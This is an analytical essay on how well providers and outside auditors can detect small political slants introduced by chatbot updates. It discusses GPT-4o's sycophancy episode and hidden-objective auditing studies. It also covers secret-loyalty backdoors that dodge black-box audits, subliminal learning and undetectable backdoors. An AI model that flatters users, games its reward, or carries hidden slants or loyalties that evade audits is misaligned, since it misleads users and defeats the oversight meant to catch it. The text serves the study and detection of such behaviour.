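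It isn't clear that OpenAI updated anything, though. Before the election the users asked "Who should I vote for?" and afterwards "Who should I have voted for?" A rule against voting advice might apply only before an election, or the model might treat the second wording as a question about history. The researchers say they can't tell these explanations apart. Asking both questions each time would have helped, since a difference in the responses before the vote would point to the wording as the cause. The users were also different people each time. Both sets of results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change as they refine their methods.

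### What the providers had published

In every case where outsiders could name the cause, the company had already published something they could match to the date. Mistral had release notes, OpenAI gave GPT-4o's versions dated names, and xAI had put Grok's prompts online. Such records cover only the changes a company chooses to document. Anthropic also publishes Opus 5's system prompt, but lists only one version, dated 24 July 2026, so no documented edit falls within the five unusual days in September. New weights, different routing or a server fault could still explain them. Vasilyev doesn't know which it was, and only Anthropic has the logs that could show the cause.

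## What providers can see in their own tests and traffic

Unlike Vasilyev, Anthropic can look up what it changed in September. With a million scored answers from each version, a provider could usually find a shift of 0.2 points, but only in something its staff measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described their checks in detail after releasing a change whose effects those checks had missed. Neither case concerned politics, but an update with a political lean would go through the same checks.

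### From training to full release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In the year after May 2024 it released five major updates, mostly to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff often tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them into a single model. That model went through five stages:

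1. In offline evaluations, staff put fixed sets of questions to the model and score its mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
2. Expert testers spend a long time talking to it. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations look mainly for direct harm that a malicious user could do. A model that fails them can't launch.
4. In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new model, and staff compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one.
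5. After the full release, staff monitor usage and feedback.

Offline evaluations would reveal a four-point shift on rent caps only if they included thousands of answers to political questions. A tester who only talks to the model could not detect it. The safety evaluations OpenAI described had a different purpose.

The A/B test is the most promising stage. Users are assigned to a model at random, and both groups use the chatbot in the same week, so an election or a scandal affects them equally. If staff scored the political answers in each group, they would avoid most of the problems of outside audits. However, the measures OpenAI listed were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which record whether people liked the answers.

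### What ratings would show

Suppose that one response in 100 is political and that an update changes 4 of every 100 political answers. Suppose users normally give 1% of responses a thumbs-down, but give one to 11% of the altered answers. The overall thumbs-down rate would then rise from 1% to 1.004%. Detecting that rise would take about 97 million responses from each group.

ChatGPT handles 18 billion messages a week, so a week-long experiment on 1% of users would produce about 180 million responses, enough to detect a 0.004-point change in the thumbs-down rate. But the update would probably change other things too. If the new model wrote slightly better recipes, the thumbs-down rate might fall by much more than 0.004 points, which would hide the political effect.

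Staff who looked only at political answers would see the thumbs-down rate rise from 1% to 1.4%. To detect that increase, they would need about 12,000 political answers per group, which each group would produce in its first 1.2 million responses. The percentages are invented, but the advantage of separating out the political answers doesn't depend on their exact values.

Even then, ratings might not change, because people object less to a slant they share. A shift towards tenants may bring more approval from tenants and more complaints from landlords, and if the two balance, the average stays the same however many people give ratings. Staff could separate the two reactions only by working out each user's politics from their chats.

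Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, is an even weaker signal. Few users would get a single altered answer in a month, and people stay or leave for many reasons unrelated to rent caps.

### An update that users liked

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed most of these stages. OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. The offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but no sycophancy test in its release process. It weighed the good results against the testers' unease and decided to launch.

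Staff then watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread complaints that ChatGPT was flattering people and even supporting their delusions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

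The flattery was obvious within three days of the first release, but it was easier to notice than a political lean would be. Flattery can appear in a conversation about anything, and it offends people on both sides of politics. In this case it was also so strong that individual answers looked absurd.

The ratings themselves were part of the cause. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, one of the scores that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to earn good ratings is likely to do well in an A/B test that counts ratings, so the test could not independently check this part of the training.

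OpenAI also wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that combining them may have caused the problem. Small political shifts could add up in the same way. If five changes each moved answers on rent caps one point towards tenants, a provider that tested them only separately could approve all five. Staff would need about 39,000 answers per version to detect any one of those shifts, but only about 1,600 to detect the five-point shift in the finished model.

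After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B test results are good.

### A fault in 0.8% of requests

The flattering model went to everyone, and a change that reaches only some requests is much harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case. On 5 August 2025, the company began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in longer texts, and those requests got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests for the model. By then, two more faults had appeared. One put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and the other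 sometimes removed the most probable token from the model's choices.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and corrected the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after it began. Several things had delayed the diagnosis:

- The evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its scores did not show what users were describing.
- The first complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback.
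- Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Some people therefore had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

Staff had also tried changes on small "canary" groups of users first, but this did not prevent the faults.

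If the wrong servers had been running a model that leaned 20 points further towards tenants, sending them 0.8% of requests would have shifted the average by 0.16 points, which is too small to detect reliably even with a million answers from each version. In the worst hour, the shift would have been 3.2 points, which could be detected reliably with about 3,800 answers from each version.

Comparing the two sets of servers directly would have been far easier, since about 100 answers from each are enough to detect a 20-point difference. Only the provider can make this comparison, because only it knows which server produced each answer, but it still needs a reason to do so. Anthropic knew that complaints had jumped on 29 August but did not at first connect them with that day's routine change. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public, which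 would help detect a political shift only if the evaluations covered politics.

A similar episode followed in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three overlapping product changes. The model's weights had not changed. One change altered how much the model reasoned by default. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of another, which was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude seemed forgetful.

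The third change was a line in the system prompt, added on 16 April, that told the model to be less wordy. Anthropic found that the line, combined with other prompt changes, made Claude's code worse, and removed it on 20 April. Staff had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first the problems did not appear in their own use of the tool or in their evaluations.

A length instruction can also move a model's political score, as The Washington Post's 30-word limit did for GPT-5.5. Staff would see such a shift only if they ran a political test after changing the instruction.

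### The tests that providers run on politics

Both companies have published tests for political bias. The table gives the smallest shift between two versions that each could usually detect, estimated with the same formula as before.

| Test | Size | Score | Smallest shift it would usually show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's question set (October 2025) | About 500 questions | Average bias from 0 to 1 | About 0.03, if single scores have an SD of 0.15 |
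| OpenAI's sample of real traffic (October 2025) | Not stated | Share of all responses with any sign of bias | Depends on the sample and on how many responses are political |
| Anthropic's paired requests (November 2025) | 1,350 pairs | Share of pairs treated even-handedly | 2.4 to 3.8 points |

OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative wording. The slower "thinking" version of GPT-5 graded each answer on the five kinds of bias. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3, an older reasoning model, scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, roughly 0.03 below GPT-4o. OpenAI gives no margin of error in its text. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a drop of 0.03 is only just large enough for 500 questions to detect reliably. The true standard deviation could be smaller,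 or as high as 0.31, the maximum possible with an average of 0.107. At that maximum, the smallest drop the test could reliably detect would be about 0.055. Asking both versions the same questions lowers this threshold, and overlap between the five questions on a topic raises it.

A provider's tests could miss an update that makes the model state a political opinion in 4 of every 100 answers where it previously stayed neutral. If the grader adds 0.5 to the score of each of those answers, the average score rises by 0.02.

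The overall score doesn't show which way a model leans, but comparing scores for differently worded questions provides a clue. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. If that difference widened after an update, staff would know that the model was treating the two sides less equally. But with only 100 questions of each wording, the threshold for each group is about 0.06, twice as high as for the whole set.

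The traffic sample is useful because it covers what people really ask. But OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01% of all responses show any sign of bias is hard to interpret because the company did not say what share of responses were political. That 0.01% would be 1% of the political responses if one response in 100 is political, and 10% if one in 1,000 is.

The share of responses that are political, which is unknown, also determines how well traffic monitoring would work. Suppose the grader flags 0.01% of all responses before an update, and the update raises the rate among political responses by four percentage points. If one response in 100 is political, the overall rate rises to 0.05%, and staff could detect that by grading about 30,000 responses from each version. If one in 1,000 is political, they would need about 1.2 million from each. OpenAI handles billions of responses a week, so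 in principle it could grade either number and detect a shift of a few points in its live traffic. But the grader would have to recognise the altered answers as biased, and it might miss many that put tenants' arguments first.

Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of prompts that make the same sort of request from opposite sides of a dispute. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, weighing evidence or telling a joke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic also scores how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

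Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic called the differences among the top four very small, which fits the formula's threshold of about 2.4 points at these scores with 1,350 independent pairs. The threshold rises to 3.8 points if results for the nine tasks on a topic have a correlation of 0.2. Anthropic reports confidence intervals but warns that results may vary between runs by somewhat more than those intervals.

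A shift in the model's positions might not change the score at all. A model that now backs the rent cap in 54% of its answers may still write equally good essays for and against it. Even if one of the nine kinds of task asks for the model's opinion, an update that makes 4 in 100 of those pairs uneven would lower the total score by less than half a point.

The grader introduces its own error. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs of answers and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while people agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. Models are therefore more consistent graders than people, though they may share errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but didn't do what the user asked, while Claude marked such pairs down.

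Providers can also introduce errors when they publish results. Eleven days after releasing its results, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's score for mentioning opposing views from 28% to 35%. That seven-point change is about three times the threshold for Anthropic's main score.

Comparing scores from different reports is riskier still. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on 2026 models and got 90% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with the 95% Anthropic reported for Opus 4.1. They got 53% for Grok 4.3, compared with 96% for Grok 4. These drops may be partly real, but Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge, while Anthropic used Claude. Settings also matter, since Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its published system prompt and found that such prompts can change even-handedness appreciably. A provider can see what an update did only by testing both versions under identical conditions, which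 it can do at any time.

### Comparing versions during training

A provider also keeps checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their answers alone, without a look inside their weights, might show when a lean first appeared. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tried this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

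The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate sample answers, and then preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour answers that people or other models have rated higher. Most of the change in the models' answers came early in the first stage. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points within the first 9% of the training. With Alpaca, a collection of computer-written instructions and answers, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Neither collection is meant to teach political views, but 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, and the models learned the pattern.

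An update meant only to make a chatbot better at following instructions could also shift its political answers. A provider that checked those answers early in supervised fine-tuning might see the shift before paying for the rest of the training.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets usually differ in style and seldom in viewpoint. But some of the changes they measured were several times larger than a four-point shift. With one popular dataset, support for immigration rose by 11 points under one training method and 18 under another, and support for action on climate change rose by 20 and 27. The largest of these is about half the 53-point rise that one method produced when the researchers deliberately wrote preference data with opposing viewpoints. A provider should therefore check for slant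 after preference optimisation as well as after the earlier training stage.

Their question set would have to be larger for that purpose. With 50 questions per topic and five answers to each, the threshold for a single topic is about 11 points, under the earlier assumptions about how much answers vary. Pooling all 550 questions would lower it to about 3.4 points, if the auditor first decided which answers on each topic count as left or right. A provider could run a hundred times as many questions. The results are less certain to carry over to commercial chatbots, which are much larger and learn from private data, often with several rounds of each kind of training.

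Checkpoints can also help staff find the cause of a shift. If answers on rent caps are steady until supervised fine-tuning and then move by six points, staff know to examine the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor who sees only the finished version would have to guess which stage of training caused the change.

### Shifts that a provider wants

Staff who measure a shift still have to decide whether it is a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers warned it about a model, but it launched the model anyway because it gave more weight to the users who liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

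Some political shifts are deliberate. Anthropic trains Claude on written character traits, including respect for traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets this as an effort to bring Claude into line with current political demands in the US, and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI". Anthropic says that it wants people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair, and that it has trained models on traits of this kind since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. But it revises the traits regularly, so the 2024 start doesn't explain why it made any particular revision. If such a revision moved Claude's answers on rent caps four points towards landlords, Anthropic might record the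 change as a correction even though a tenant would see it as a new slant.

Whether a provider detects a slant can depend on which measure it chooses. OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers from its own staff, so an update that brings ChatGPT's answers closer to that standard will lower the bias score, whether the answers moved left or right. The system prompt that Phan and colleagues tested raised Claude's score for framing by about 12 points and lowered its score for helpfulness by about as much. Whether a company kept that prompt would depend on which score it cared about more.

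The public may not hear about either decision. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, though it has since promised to explain subtle changes too. Companies write post-mortems about changes they regret, so if staff saw a four-point political shift and approved of it, they would have no reason to write one. Outsiders would have to find the shift in the release notes or measure it themselves.

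## Audits of models with a deliberately planted slant

An outsider who tests a new model and finds no political shift can't tell whether the model stayed the same or the test was too weak. Researchers can check how good a test is by training a hidden tendency into a model and seeing whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

### Searching blind

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, a hidden aim unrelated to politics. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that tools for reading its internal state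 could reveal the aim.

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Three of the behaviours are political slants:

- a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions;
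- scepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation;
- concern for animal welfare so strong that the model withholds information from users who might harm animals.

Another behaviour, a subtle bias towards self-promotion, is a commercial slant. Most of the others, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, aren't slants.

The investigator could chat with a model and change its system prompt. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if another language model judged that one of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of every model with each set of tools.

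| What the investigator had | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper model that set up many conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
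| Chat, and reports from Petri, an automated auditing program, on its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, and answers the model gave after researchers had pushed its internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model seems to have helped because it produced many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The honesty tool made the investigator less effective because models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

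Sheshadri and colleagues give detailed results for two slants, one much easier to detect than the other. Using chat alone, the investigator identified the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. With one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, it identified the slant in only 1 of 16. One likely reason is that few testers think to bring up a specific AI bill. A sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, raised the count to 8 of 16 by pointing the investigator towards AI governance. The helper model's plain-text prompts raised it to 15.

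The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools for reading the models' internals raised the success rate on the easiest group and lowered it on some of the harder ones.

These rates don't translate directly into the chance of catching a slanted update. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often the investigator would have flagged a model without one. The investigator also knew there was something to find. But it could question only the altered model, whereas an auditor with a baseline can compare old and new answers. The researchers didn't plant the same slant at several strengths, so the results give no detection threshold in points.

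### Comparing a model's internals

A provider can also compare the activations of two versions, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did so in four steps:

1. Run 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through the model before and after fine-tuning.
2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones for the first five tokens of each text, and average the differences.
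3. Translate the average difference into the words it makes more likely. For a model trained to love cats, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".
4. Give the results to an AI investigator, which could also put questions to both versions.

The test covered 33 models in which researchers had planted false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a love of cats. An investigator with access to the activations identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models after five questions. Without the activations, an investigator identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

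A slant from a real update would probably be much harder to find. The traces shrank sharply when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, and once that text made up half the data, the investigator on average no longer did well enough to name the purpose of the training. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. An update usually involves broad training, and a political slant might be a minor side effect.

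*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares detection methods based on weights, activations and output probabilities. The researchers planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. One was a negative view of a single person, which is close to a political slant. The best method, which used the weights, put a word naming the behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and no method worked on every variant designed to evade detection.

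They also trained control models on the same prompts with ordinary answers. Two apparent detections also showed up in the controls, so the methods had detected the subject of the training rather than the backdoor. An auditor without controls could similarly mistake subject matter for slant in an update trained on many news articles about one politician.

Comparing two models' internal activity can reveal a slant that nobody planted and the auditor hadn't thought to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their program sorted the models' internal activity into shared features and features unique to one model. The unique features included agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening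 the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, and adjusting the Qwen feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off.

These features show the direction of a slant but not how many ordinary answers it affects. Two successive versions of one chatbot probably also differ less than an American and a Chinese model do.

Outsiders can't examine the internals of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but this may not limit their audits much. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between models in plain words, which worked about as well as a method based on internal features. An auditor could try the same method to compare stored August answers with new September ones.

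### Political slants of different sizes

None of these studies planted a left or right slant at several strengths. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) came closest in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions with left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers, all in dry academic prose, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. They then asked the models about unrelated subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and an LLM judge scored the lean of each answer from 0 to 1.

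| Training data | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|
| 200 right-leaning economics answers | 0.19 to the right |
| 200 left-leaning economics answers | 0.17 to the left |
| 62 right-leaning answers to practical business questions | 0.14 to the right |
| 62 left-leaning answers to practical business questions | 0.13 to the left |
| 50 workplace advice answers that stressed systemic causes | 0.15 to the left |

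The same pattern appeared in multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. The models' scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a provider that checked only general ability would have missed the slant. Even the balanced economics answers moved the model slightly to the right.

This spread to other subjects helps auditors. A slant introduced through economics may also show up in answers about crime, so an auditor doesn't have to guess exactly where it started.

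Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, shifted much less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. If scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.25, an auditor would need about 30 answers from each version to detect the large shifts in GPT-4.1, but about 600 to detect the shift of 0.04. Graham and colleagues knew which way they had trained each model, so this was not a blind test. A blind version would show how small a political slant auditors can find. Researchers could plant slants of, say, 2, 4, 8 and 20 points, add some models with no planted slant, and ask auditors which models lean and in which direction.

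### One topic, or one kind of conversation

A slant is harder to find if it is weak, affects few topics or appears only in certain conversations. Even a strong slant can look weak on average if it affects few topics or conversations.

Suppose 1% of political questions concern rent caps, and an update moves the answers to those questions 20 points towards tenants but changes nothing else. The average shift over all political questions is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points. An auditor who asks about rent caps can detect the 20-point shift with about 100 answers from each version. An auditor who pools random political questions into a single score needs about 980,000 from each. That is roughly 10,000 times as many, because pooling makes the shift 100 times smaller and the number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift.

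Now suppose the slant also requires the user to mention owning a small business. If such users ask a tenth of the rent cap questions, the average shift falls to 0.02 points.

| How the auditor asks | Answers needed from each version if the slant affects everyone who asks about rent caps | Answers needed if it affects only business owners |
|---|---|---|
| About rent caps, as a business owner | 100 | 100 |
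| About each of 100 topics, without describing the user | 23,000 | No number is enough |
| Random questions from real users, pooled into one score | 980,000 | 98 million |

The second row applies if the 100 topics include rent caps, and its figure allows for the false alarms that come with 100 tests. Checking topics separately takes far fewer answers than pooling them, but it misses a slant that depends on something the auditor never mentions. The auditor could ask about each topic as each of 50 kinds of user, which takes 5,000 tests and about 1.7 million answers from each version, but this would still miss a slant that depends on some other kind of user.

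Ordinary questionnaires cover much less. An auditor who picked 62 questions at random from those people ask about politics would have a 54% chance of including none about rent caps. If one question did concern rent caps, asking it 25 times before the update and 25 times after would usually detect only shifts of about 40 points or more.

Lamerton and Roger trained three small models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only in a narrow kind of conversation. The models did so in about 70% of conversations of that kind and in at most 2.5% of other conversations that looked similar.

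The researchers then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty and collected 30 answers for each combination of model and method. How often they succeeded depended on what the auditor's questions took for granted:

- **That a secret loyalty might exist:** no answer revealed it.
- **Which kind of conversation triggered it, but not whom it favoured:** no answer revealed it.
- **Which politician it favoured, but not the trigger:** the best method revealed it in 17% of answers, or 5 of 30, and many methods never did.

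Petri, the automated auditor, couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals either, unless it knew the politician.

Auditing was still difficult when Petri was given both the politician and the trigger. People reading its conversations found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of those with the altered models, but the smallest unaltered model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. Leading questions can produce the suspected slant in a clean model, so an auditor has to ask the old version the same questions.

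The planted behaviour was also extreme, so anyone who triggered it would have recognised it. A 20-point lean on rent caps would not stand out even in a conversation that triggered it.

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. A language model that rated samples of 100 training conversations for suspicious content picked out planted ones even when they made up a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell. Normally only the provider can run this check. It can find the problem before the model answers anyone, so the provider doesn't have to guess the topic or the trigger.

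### A preference passed on through numbers

Reading the training data works only if the slant is visible there. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference, such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model often became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

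Later work has studied the effect in models that also process images. In one experiment from *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), training raised the rate at which students chose the teacher's favourite from 30.5% to 40.4%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which the preference can be for a country, such as the United Kingdom. Human readers and LLM judges find little or no trace of the preference in the training data. As far as these results go, neither paper's experiments concern a left or right slant, so extending the effect to party politics is an inference.

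The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open-weight models it depended on the settings of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They couldn't check whether the same holds for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

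The size of the effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. If a political preference behaved like this, an audit through an API without the consumer product's system prompt could miss most of it.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer from teacher to student is most consistent when both derive from the same model, though it can also occur between different models when the training questions are broad. A provider that fine-tunes a model on text written by a slanted model of the same origin could therefore pass on the slant, even after removing every political sentence from the text.

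Subliminal learning makes the cause of a slant harder to trace, but an auditor can still find the student's preference easily by asking questions and comparing the answers, without knowing the cause. Minder and colleagues examined a model that had learned to prefer cats through subliminal learning, and their investigator identified the preference from the model's activations without asking it any questions.

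### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Cryptography sets a stricter limit on what an auditor can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants by making a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

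The paper proves two results about whether the bank could discover this:

- **The bank can only submit applications and see the decisions.** Without the key, it can't feasibly find even one application on which the altered program and an honest one disagree. This holds for any model of this kind.
- **The bank can also inspect the whole program and its training data.** It still can't tell whether the program has a backdoor. The proofs cover only particular training methods, one of them for networks with a single hidden layer.

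Both results assume that the bank has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The first relies on the security of digital signatures, which people use to prove that a message is genuine. The second relies on other problems, some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorems cover classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but not chatbots that write text partly at random.

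The results also don't show whether an auditor can find an average slant. A backdoor can be undetectable only if the inputs that trigger it are vanishingly rare among ordinary ones, since ordinary testing would otherwise find them. An update that changes 4 in every 100 answers on rent caps affects responses to ordinary questions, so an auditor who collects enough answers can detect the change.

The theorem is more relevant to a slant triggered by a secret phrase. Testing might never find such a slant, but the slant would affect only conversations that contain the phrase. To influence many people, a slant has to appear in conversations that many people have, and an auditor can have those conversations too.

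The 20-point slant on rent caps lies between these cases. It is not cryptographically hidden, but an auditor who didn't test the model on rent caps could miss it for years.
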